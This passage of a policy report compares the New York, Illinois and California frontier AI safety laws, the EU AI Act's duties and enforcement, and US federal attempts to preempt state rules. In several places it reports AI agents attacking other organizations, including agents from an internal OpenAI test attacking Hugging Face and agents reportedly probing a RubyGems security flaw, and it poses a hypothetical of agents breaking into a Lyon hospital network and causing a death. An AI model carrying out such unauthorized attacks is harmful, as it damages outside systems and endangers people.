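Gounardes and Bores did save several provisions, which they listed in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has occurred. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how the developers handle each topic. A new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, will administer the law, and the large developers will fund the office.

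The office may be the most important of these additions because it can write rules, including new reporting and publication requirements. If it wants a detailed account of what went wrong in an incident, for example, it can require one. California officials mostly have to ask the legislature for such changes.

Large developers must also file a statement every two years naming their offices, contacts and major owners. They may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. This requirement is weaker than a licence because the office can't refuse a statement on the grounds that a model is dangerous, and the penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day.

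The final act has no section on whistleblowers. Employees probably lose less protection than this omission suggests, because New York's general labor law already protects workers who report a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to the public.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois had at least two frontier bills in 2026. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026) followed California closely and proposed a public computing cluster called ILCompute, after California's CalCompute. Representative Daniel Didech's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act* (Illinois General Assembly) also covered large chatbot providers and required outside audits of large frontier developers. The bill that became law, Senate Bill 315 (SB 315), has the title of Edly-Allen's bill and requires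 audits, but it omits ILCompute and the child protection rules. It passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to MeriTalk.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, as signed, takes its thresholds, definitions and ten framework topics from California. Its 72-hour deadline, registration statement, fees and penalties match New York's. It also repeats a drafting error from New York's act, a penalty for operating a "large frontier model", which neither state defines.

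From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. It may see everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted documents. This right is broader than the one METR and Redwood Research had when they investigated the Hugging Face attack. But the developer can make auditors read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

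The auditor reports on whether the developer substantially complied with the act's rules on frameworks and disclosure, describes any material deviations, and assesses the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted version, so officials may have less information than the auditor they rely on.

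The audit checks whether a developer follows its own framework, not whether its model is safe. If the framework says only that the developer will consider appropriate safeguards, the auditor can confirm that it considered them. A yearly audit may give lawyers another reason to keep the framework vague. The audit works best for catching a developer that has made specific promises and quietly stopped keeping them.

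Illinois also gives whistleblowers more protection than SB 53 does. Like California, it has special rules for employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents. But it amended its general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee, including an engineer on an unrelated team, who reports a violation of the AI act in good faith.

### The three laws compared

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The institute, a conservative think tank, considers mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up.

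| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 |
| Frontier model | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large frontier developer | Annual revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Same | Same |
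| Framework | How the developer "approaches" ten topics | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | Same as California |
| Critical safety incident | Four kinds | Same | Same |
| Deadline for reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if lives are at imminent risk | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
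| Registration and fee | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to New York | The whole act, if the federal standard requires audits |

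### How the text spread

SB 53 inspired the final texts of the New York and Illinois frameworks, as Singer, Bateman and colleagues write. But New York's legislature first passed RAISE more than three months before Newsom signed SB 53. That earlier version was modeled on SB 1047, which had failed in California, and the final version was modeled on SB 53 instead.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says the three laws form what "appears to be an intentionally coordinated set". The sponsors in all three states clearly knew each other by September 2026, when they jointly called for a safety pact between the laboratories, but the laws had already passed by then, so the shared wording is better evidence of coordination. Politicians also said openly that they wanted a common rule. Hochul said her law created a "unified benchmark" with California's, according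 to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Illinois lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported from the signing. With that share, the states could together produce a California effect.

OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, while trade groups warned about liability, audit standards and the effect on open-source work, according to Particle News' *Illinois passes bill requiring annual third-party audits of frontier AI*. The largest developers had reason to support the bill, because a company that already complies with SB 53 loses little when another state adopts the same text and may lose a lot if that state writes its own. Its support for a copied law is therefore weak evidence that it would support a stricter one. SB 315's audit requirement is an exception because it adds a real burden.

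Advocacy groups also worked across state lines. Encode, for example, co-sponsored SB 53 and campaigned for RAISE. The groups' role in drafting is harder to document than the governors' because most of it happens in private.

Industry money mostly went to opponents of these laws. Gounardes and Bores said that technology lobbyists and venture capitalists spent millions trying to kill or weaken RAISE. Leading the Future, a political fund that started with more than $100 million from donors including the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made Bores its first target when he ran for Congress. OpenAI backed the Illinois law while Brockman helped pay for the campaign against Bores, a sponsor of New York's. It's unclear how much this money changed the laws. The spending did not stop RAISE, but it may have made California's text attractive to Hochul because she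 could sign it without a fight over every clause.

### Patchwork or common standard

Critics of state regulation see these laws as part of a wider problem. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a patchwork of rules is costly and confusing and that a federal AI law should displace it. The R Street Institute's *AI Policy Contagion* objects to states copying one another's laws, arguing that this spreads bad mandates. The Trump administration has cited RAISE as an example of "woke" state law, according to the Institute for Family Studies, though the act has no rules on discrimination or on the opinions a model may express.

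Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about whether the state laws form a patchwork. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the Illinois act part of "an emerging patchwork". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as "substantially harmonized" and in effect a national standard. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) finds them very similar apart from the audit requirement.

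The table supports the second view. A developer can comply with all three laws by following the strictest rule in each row, and the laws use the same definitions of a frontier model, a large frontier developer and a critical safety incident. "Patchwork" better describes state rules on automated decisions, where Colorado and California use different tests for which software is covered.

The audit would require the most work from a developer. Staff would have to collect evidence that the company had kept each promise in its framework and give outsiders access to documents it normally keeps confidential. But the company would need only one audit a year, and people in every state could read the published version. A small auditing industry may struggle to meet the 2028 deadline.

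To meet the 72-hour deadline, a developer also needs people ready to decide, even over a weekend, whether an event meets a difficult legal definition. Once it has them, sending California the same short statement takes very little extra effort. Filing ownership details in New York and Illinois on different schedules is little more than a nuisance for a company with $500 million in revenue.

The compliance costs of New York's rulemaking power are harder to estimate. If its office demands a particular format or much more detail, developers may have to produce a separate set of documents or adopt New York's version everywhere. The three states could also come to apply their laws differently without amending them, because three attorneys general and three sets of courts will decide what "materially increased" risk means. A developer that breaks a single promise could face three lawsuits and up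 to $3 million in penalties, or $7 million if New York and Illinois both treat it as a repeat violation.

The clauses on federal standards could also make the laws diverge. If Congress created an incident-reporting system without audits, California and New York could accept it in place of their own reporting rules, but Illinois could not.

Officials could remove some of the duplication themselves. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. New York's act lets its office pass reports to other governments, so a state without a frontier law could also learn of an incident.

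More states may copy California's law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. Representative Sarah Lightner, a Republican, introduced the Michigan bill (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The bigger threat to uniformity is probably California itself. If it adopts the mandatory testing and shutdown powers that Newsom's agencies recommended in November, the New York and Illinois laws will match only California's older, less demanding rules.

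## One frontier model under European and state rules

A developer that sells a frontier model in the United States usually sells it in Europe too, so it has to follow the EU's AI Act as well as state laws. Suppose a San Francisco company with $20 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and releases it in both markets on the same day. The company is a large frontier developer under California's SB 53, and it also has duties under the AI Act.

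### How the EU reaches a company in San Francisco

The AI Act covers any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) explained in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there, according to Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024). The law firm Steptoe reports that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, generally counts a language model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations.

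The EU act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The definition quoted in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* describes this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market through their reach or through harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The act presumes systemic risk above 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the San Francisco company's model used 30 times that amount. The company may still argue that its model poses no systemic risk, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The EU duties don't depend on revenue, so a start-up with a model this large and $10 million in sales would have most of the same duties as Google under EU law, but only the basic ones under California law.

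### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 applies to every general-purpose model. The developer must document how it trained and tested the model, and give the AI Office those documents on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It also needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including honoring opt-outs from data mining by authors and publishers. It must publish a summary of its training content using the AI Office's template, which requires more than California's AB 2013, such as a list of the web domains that supplied the most scraped material.

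Article 55 applies only to models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the hardware they run on.

The duty to reduce risks is the biggest difference from SB 53. California can enforce the safeguards a developer promises in its own framework, but the Commission can find a developer's safeguards inadequate even if the developer kept every promise.

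### The Code of Practice

The two articles leave most of the detail to a voluntary code, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published on July 10, 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Developers can show that they comply with the act by following the code, and those that do not sign must prove compliance some other way.

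OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU code of practice. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, and the Commission's list of signatories includes none of the large Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

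The safety chapter requires signatories to assess four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; loss of control; and harmful manipulation of people. Signatories must also normally bring in independent outside evaluators, whereas SB 53 only requires a developer to disclose whether it used any.

The code still leaves many decisions to the companies. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, points out that developers decide what "safe" means, which test results are conclusive and when to stop testing, and do not have to disclose that these are choices. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them. SB 53's frameworks have a similar weakness, but the Commission is better placed to challenge a poor choice.

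### What Brussels can do

The developers' duties began on August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It can demand documents, test a model itself, require corrections, and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the EU market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog. For the San Francisco company, 3% would be $600 million. California's SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

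The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, who represents model providers in the EU. More than 30 companies received requests, and those whose models carry systemic risk had to answer extra questions. The office has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' attacks on other organizations. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the office judged the documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). By early December the Commission had apparently not fined any developer under these rules.

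The AI Office is small for this job. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that it had 145 staff in July, including 38 on its safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for another 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The think tank Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 people for general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

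### What the simplification package changed

In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through a simplification package called the AI Omnibus, which barely changed the rules for frontier models. The European Commission's online text of *Article 53*, current to July 27, 2026, marks the package's amendments and shows none. According to Lawfare, the original proposal also did not directly affect the Commission's powers to demand documents, test models and require corrections.

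The package mainly delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules had been due in August 2026. They will now apply from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Colorado's new act and California's privacy rules on automated decisions will therefore start 11 months before the European rules that Colorado once imitated.

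Since December 2, 2026, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content showing people without their consent. The San Francisco company would have to check any image generator it offers with the model against this ban.

### The release, step by step

The timeline below assumes the company has signed the whole Code of Practice and has already published its framework in California. Steps marked "Code" come from the Code of Practice rather than the act.

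| When | Brussels | Sacramento |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission | Nothing |
| Within four weeks of that notice | Complete a safety framework, then send it to the AI Office within five working days (Code) | Nothing new |
| During development | Assess risks at set points in training (Code) | Send a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
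| By release day | Publish the training summary, finish the technical documents and copyright policy, and send the AI Office a full model report (Code) | Publish a transparency report and a training-data summary |
| After changing the framework | Send the new version within five working days (Code) | Publish the new version and the reasons within 30 days, if the change is material |
| Every six months | Update the model report if the model is still among the company's most capable (Code) | Nothing |
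| Every year | Review the framework (Code) | Review the framework |

The first European deadline can fall before training starts, because a company that reserves computing power for months knows roughly how many operations it will use. European regulators can therefore learn of a model long before the public does. The AI Office also receives the framework and the model report essentially unredacted. The documents for California are shorter and omit trade secrets, but anyone can read them.

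### A serious incident, step by step

Now suppose agents running on the released model break into a hospital's network in Lyon. The emergency department's computers fail, ambulances have to go elsewhere, and a patient dies.

| Time after the company finds out | Brussels, under the code | Sacramento |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 24 hours | – | Warn a suitable authority if anyone is still in imminent danger |
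| 2 days | First report, if the disruption of critical infrastructure is serious and irreversible | – |
| 5 days | First report of a serious cybersecurity breach | – |
| 10 days | First report of a death | – |
| 15 days | First report of serious injury or serious damage to property | Report to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Every four weeks until resolved | Progress report | – |
| 60 days after it is resolved | Final report | – |

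From January 2027, New York's 72-hour deadline will fall in the middle of this list. A sensible company would gather the facts once, for the earliest deadline, and reuse them for the later ones.

The two governments' reporting rules differ much more when nobody is hurt. The European code still requires a report of a serious breach within five days. California would probably require none, for the same reason it required none after the Hugging Face attack.

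These European deadlines apply to companies that signed the safety chapter. The act itself requires a report "without undue delay" but does not make clear how serious an incident must be. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face attack but filed no formal report on a May incident at RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw there, but OpenAI could not confirm this. Euractiv suggests the company may be interpreting its reporting duty narrowly. The Commission confirmed that it had received no report, but that does not settle whether OpenAI broke the law.

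### Models that are not on the market

The AI Act is written like a product safety law, and most of its duties apply only once a company places a model on the EU market. It excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before then, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. The agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test, so lawyers disagree about whether the act applied.

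*The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, by Küsters, concludes that the research exclusion probably put the attack outside the EU's reporting rules. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, by Herbosch and Hannes Bastians (2026), argues that OpenAI had to report the attack but that future incidents may escape the requirement. The trade group Digital SME Alliance points out that one of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a released product available in Europe. That strengthens the case for reporting, but the same argument would not apply if every model in a future attack were unreleased.

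The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a developer's duties run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The early notification deadline supports this reading, since it would make little sense if the act did not cover models in training. But the researcher Gianmarco Gori told Soares that experts have not yet agreed on how the office can use its powers before a developer releases a model. The Commission's reading is most convincing for a model that the developer later sells in Europe, and least convincing for one that it never sells anywhere.

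According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a systemic-risk model can count as being on the market if its developer uses it in its own systems, even for purely internal processes. However, the act defines "putting into service" as use in the EU, so the San Francisco company could argue that the act did not apply to a model it used only in its California offices to write code.

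SB 53 avoids much of this difficulty because it covers anyone who has begun to train a frontier model, though the difference is smaller than it looks. Huxiu's legal commentary *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) notes that the states' main disclosure duties still begin at deployment and reach earlier stages only indirectly, through internal-use assessments and, in Illinois, audits.

### What each government adds

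State law requires more public disclosure than EU law. The EU requires the company to publish its training summary but keeps the company's technical documents confidential. Signatories of the code publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires the company to publish its framework and transparency report in every case, which allowed The Midas Project to compare OpenAI's promises with its releases.

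SB 53 also lets employees who work on the relevant risks sue in California if the company retaliates against them for whistleblowing. EU law forbids retaliation against people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has a confidential tool for whistleblowers, but an engineer fired in San Francisco would have trouble enforcing a European right in an American court. SB 53's quarterly summaries on internal use also have no clear equivalent in the AI Act.

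California's attorney general is a local enforcer whose subpoenas the company cannot easily ignore. He is also less exposed to trade threats than the Commission, because Washington can put pressure on a state in other ways but cannot impose tariffs on it. When the Commission fined Google €890 million under a different law in July, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price".

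Only the EU requires the company to reduce systemic risks to an acceptable level, help the businesses that build on its model, and announce when it expects a model to pass a compute threshold. Only the Commission can insist on testing the model or have it taken off the market. The EU's definition of risk is also broader. A model that manipulated millions of voters could pose a systemic risk under EU rules, but would not fit California's definition of catastrophic risk unless it also contributed to mass casualties or at least $1 billion in damage.

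### One document for both regulators

A developer could write one framework, send the full text to Brussels and post a redacted copy for California. SB 53 makes this easier because, as FPF notes, a framework must describe how the developer follows national and international standards. A company can therefore refer to the European code in its Californian document.

Some evidence suggests that OpenAI works this way. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported on July 31, 2026, two days before European enforcement began, that the company had set out how its safety, security and transparency work matched the code. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May to comply with SB 53 is probably better evidence. It covers the same four risks as the European code, including harmful manipulation, which SB 53 does not mention, so OpenAI very likely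 wrote it with the European code in mind too.

However, a shared document may not be the one that governs a company's decisions. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which is why The Midas Project complained. This is evidence about only one company, and outsiders can't easily check whether others do the same because the versions sent to Brussels are confidential.

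### Whether Europe already sets the global rule

The start of enforcement made Brussels "the world's top AI regulator", according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). That is a fair description of its legal powers, because no US state can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover, and the European threshold covers many more models.

It is unclear whether Europe wrote the rules that others now follow. State Senator Scott Wiener expanded SB 53 on July 9, 2025, the day before the Commission published the final code. He could have read earlier drafts, but both texts also resemble the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already adopted. Much of the similarity probably comes from those policies. If so, the similarity is not really a Brussels effect, because the standard did not start in Europe.

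The Brussels effect should be strongest for work that a developer does only once. If the San Francisco company hires outside evaluators or protects its model better against theft to satisfy the AI Office, Americans benefit too, because they use the same model. The effect is weaker for documents, which the company can send to Brussels without showing anyone else. It is also weak if a company can do without European customers for a while. In 2024 Meta kept its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

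The Commission has not yet used its strongest powers. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that the first three to six months of enforcement would probably set the tone for years. After four months, the main result has been requests for information. Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the frontier laboratories, which would give the EU far more knowledge of unreleased models than any state has. Europe's influence will be easier to judge when the Commission orders a developer to change a model and the developer has to choose whether to change it everywhere or only for Europeans.

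## Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Republicans in Washington tried to remove the states' AI rules while the European Union was adding rules for frontier developers. They failed twice in 2025 to pass a ban on state AI laws. President Trump then pursued the same goal through an executive order, and in 2026 members of both parties began to negotiate what states should get in return for giving up part of their authority.

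### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill, Trump's tax and spending package. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws that limited, restricted or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, but would have let them keep laws that made AI easier to use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The House proposed no federal rules to replace the state ones.

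The Senate took up the package under reconciliation, a procedure that lets a simple majority pass a budget bill instead of the 60 votes most bills need. A reconciliation bill may not include provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain ban on state AI laws would probably have broken that rule, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas made the moratorium a condition of new broadband funding. A state that wanted a share of the $500 million would have had to stop enforcing its AI laws.

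The Senate text replaced the House's express preemption, which a state cannot refuse, with a condition on a grant. A state could have kept its AI laws by giving up the money. Opponents warned that the wording also put older broadband grants at risk, which would have made refusal very expensive for rural states.

State attorneys general objected, and more than 260 state legislators called the plan "reckless" (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Cruz negotiated a five-year version with Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, which protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. Blackburn then abandoned the deal, and on July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

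The opposition was smaller than that vote suggests. Even Cruz voted for removal once the deal had collapsed, so the count is weak evidence of how many senators would accept a narrower ban.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Majority Leader Steve Scalise said that Republican leaders wanted to use the National Defense Authorization Act to ban enforcement of state AI laws. Congress passes that act every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump backed the idea the next day, writing that the country needed one federal standard or China would "easily catch us". He told Congress to put the standard in the defense bill or pass it separately.

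The defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate, so it needed support from Democrats. One of them, Brian Schatz of Hawaii, called the ban "a poison pill". Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference, a civil rights coalition, told Quinlan that nobody could argue the ban had anything to do with defense. Negotiators left the ban out of the final bill.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. His stated aim was a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to a commentary by the Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group (WLF (2026)). Several of the order's tools came from the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which had proposed withholding broadband money from states with burdensome AI laws.

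Trump told the attorney general to form a litigation task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. Its lawyers may argue that a law burdens interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal rules or is otherwise unlawful. The task force has the firmest legal basis of the federal tools, since the Justice Department can sue states without new legislation. But winning is difficult after the 2023 pork case and without a general federal AI statute to cite. The department's best-known move so far is its intervention in xAI's suit against Colorado.

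Trump gave the Commerce Department 90 days, until March 2026, to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws. At a minimum, the review had to list laws that make models alter truthful outputs or that compel disclosures that violate the First Amendment. The order uses this list to choose targets for lawsuits and decide which states lose money, but listing a law does not invalidate it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), a late-November account of the administration's moves, mentions no published list.

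Congress created the $42 billion Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program in 2021 to extend internet service to places without it. The administration cut the cost of building those networks, which left roughly half the money for other purposes. The order denies states with onerous AI laws their share of the remaining money. Trump also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their discretionary grants, such as a promise from a state not to enforce its AI law while it receives the money.

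The Constitution lets Congress attach conditions to federal spending, but courts require those conditions to be clear and related to the purpose of the grant. Congress did not mention AI laws when it created BEAD, and a rule about hiring software has little to do with laying broadband cable. A state that lost money would therefore have a strong case, but it might wait years for a ruling, and a governor who needs the money to balance a budget may prefer not to risk losing it.

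**Federal agencies.** The order asks the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override state ones. The FCC regulates telephone, broadcasting and cable companies, and its authority may not extend to chatbots. Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for State AI Regulation* points out that in 2016 an appeals court overturned an earlier FCC attempt to override state laws, which restricted city-owned broadband networks in North Carolina and Tennessee. Trump also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) to explain when federal consumer protection law overrides state AI laws.

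The order also directs White House advisers to draft legislation for Congress, but bars them from proposing to override state laws on child safety, data centers or a state's own use of AI. That exemption applies to the draft legislation, so it would not by itself stop the task force from suing over a child safety law.

### What needs an act of Congress

A president can direct federal lawyers, ask agencies to use their existing powers, and put pressure on states that depend on federal money, but he can't repeal a state law or create a new federal rule that overrides one. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), wrote four days after the order that the president "does not have the authority to 'eliminate' state laws".

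A federal agency can preempt state law only by using power that Congress gave it, so declaring a state law preempted is not enough. In 2009 the Supreme Court gave no weight to the Food and Drug Administration's statement that its labeling rules blocked state injury suits, because Congress had given the agency no power to decide that question.

Only Congress can override state AI laws as a class. WLF, which tends to oppose state regulation, concluded in June 2026 that doing so would require a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved. The main reason is the Senate's 60-vote requirement.

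### Pressure on Utah

The administration has also asked legislators to drop a bill. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in the Utah House and a former Google employee, sponsored an AI transparency bill. It would have protected whistleblowers and required the largest frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection. In February the White House wrote to a leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it unfixable. The bill did not pass that session.

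The letter had no legal force, and Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, had defended the states' right to regulate AI. But Republican legislators have reasons to avoid a public quarrel with a Republican president, while the Democrats who run Illinois could gain from one. Illinois passed a stricter bill a few months later. Informal pressure may therefore work best on Republican-led states, which the administration has the least need to sue. It is hard to be sure that the letter caused Utah's bill to fail, though, since many bills fail in a short session without federal pressure.

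Utah's frontier safety bill also covered child protection, which the executive order had treated as a proper subject for states, but this was evidently not enough to make the bill acceptable.

### The March 2026 framework

On March 20, 2026, the White House published the legislative recommendations that Trump had ordered. It asked Congress to act, but the recommendations themselves did not change any law, according to Morgan Lewis' *White House AI Framework Puts Federal Preemption at the Center* (2026).

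The framework would have let states keep enforcing general laws, such as those against fraud and child sexual abuse material. According to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, Congress would have overridden their other laws on developing and using AI, and the framework proposed few federal restrictions in return. That made it closer to the 2025 moratorium than to a national safety law.

Technology companies and venture capitalists praised the plan. Legislators in the states with the strictest laws criticized it, and it put the administration in conflict with Republican as well as Democratic states, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Irks State Lawmakers Fearing Weaker Rules* (2026).

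### The FTC's theory about "ideological" laws

On July 1 the FTC voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement about the accuracy of AI. The agency proposed that a law like Colorado's 2024 act is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Sequeira called the proposal an attack on state laws over ideology.

The theory depends on the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Suppose software scores job applicants, and a state law makes the vendor adjust the scores because they disfavor older people. If the original scores were accurate, the argument goes, the adjusted ones mislead the employer who buys them. The vendor then cannot obey both laws, so the federal ban prevails.

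This argument has two problems. An adjusted score is not necessarily false, because it is a prediction about who will be good at a job, not a fact like a date of birth. A vendor that tells its customers how it calculates the scores is not deceiving them, so it can usually obey both laws.

A policy statement also does not bind courts. EPIC told the FTC on July 31 that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The statement was still a proposal in late November, and no court appears to have ruled on its theory.

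### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4, 2026, with two more members from each party. Obernolte had supported the 2025 moratorium. Trahan had favored more oversight of AI and wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model persuaded her to back the bill.

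MLex's *US Reps. Obernolte, Trahan unveil framework to preempt state AI development laws* (2026) quotes a federal proposal that would have barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". Development meant what a developer does before deploying a model, including setting training objectives, training, fine-tuning, and deciding whether the model is safe enough to release. States would have kept their general civil rights, privacy and labor laws, injury claims, and rules on how companies deploy and use AI.

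The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as laws the bill would "federalize", and California's training-data law, AB 2013, and part of its AI watermark law as laws it would preempt. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the bill itself does not make this distinction. The state provisions in both groups would have stopped applying. The bill would have replaced the frontier laws with similar federal duties, but it would have given smaller developers no federal duties in place of AB 2013.

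It was less clear how much other state law would have been overridden. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects courts to look at what a state law does, not at how the legislature labels it (Bullock, 2026, *Congress Should Do Something*). He relies on a 2012 case about California's ban on selling meat from pigs that could not walk. Federal law stopped states from adding rules on how slaughterhouses operate, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban was in effect such a rule. A state law on chatbots might also be overridden if companies could comply only by retraining their models.

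On that reading, the draft would also have displaced Colorado's new law on automated decisions, parts of a Texas AI law and some of California's privacy regulations. Bullock thinks many critics would have dropped their opposition if the sponsors had limited the clause to the three frontier laws. He thinks the larger loss would be the laws that states would otherwise pass between 2027 and 2029.

### What the draft offered in return

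Much of the federal text came from SB 53, including its thresholds for frontier models and large frontier developers. The federal audit requirement went further than any state's. A large frontier developer would have had to bring in a federally licensed auditor within a year of enactment and every six months after that. The auditor would have checked whether the developer followed its own framework, as Illinois will require, and whether that framework was good enough.

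The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) set an unusual standard, requiring a developer to reduce risk until a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. This cost-benefit test had no maximum level of danger. An auditor who believed a model would cure several diseases might have had to accept a considerable chance of disaster, and two honest auditors could easily have disagreed about whether a model passed.

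The draft also defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the states do. Its definition included any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt, so it would probably have covered the attack on Hugging Face the following month. But it left out models that deceive their developers.

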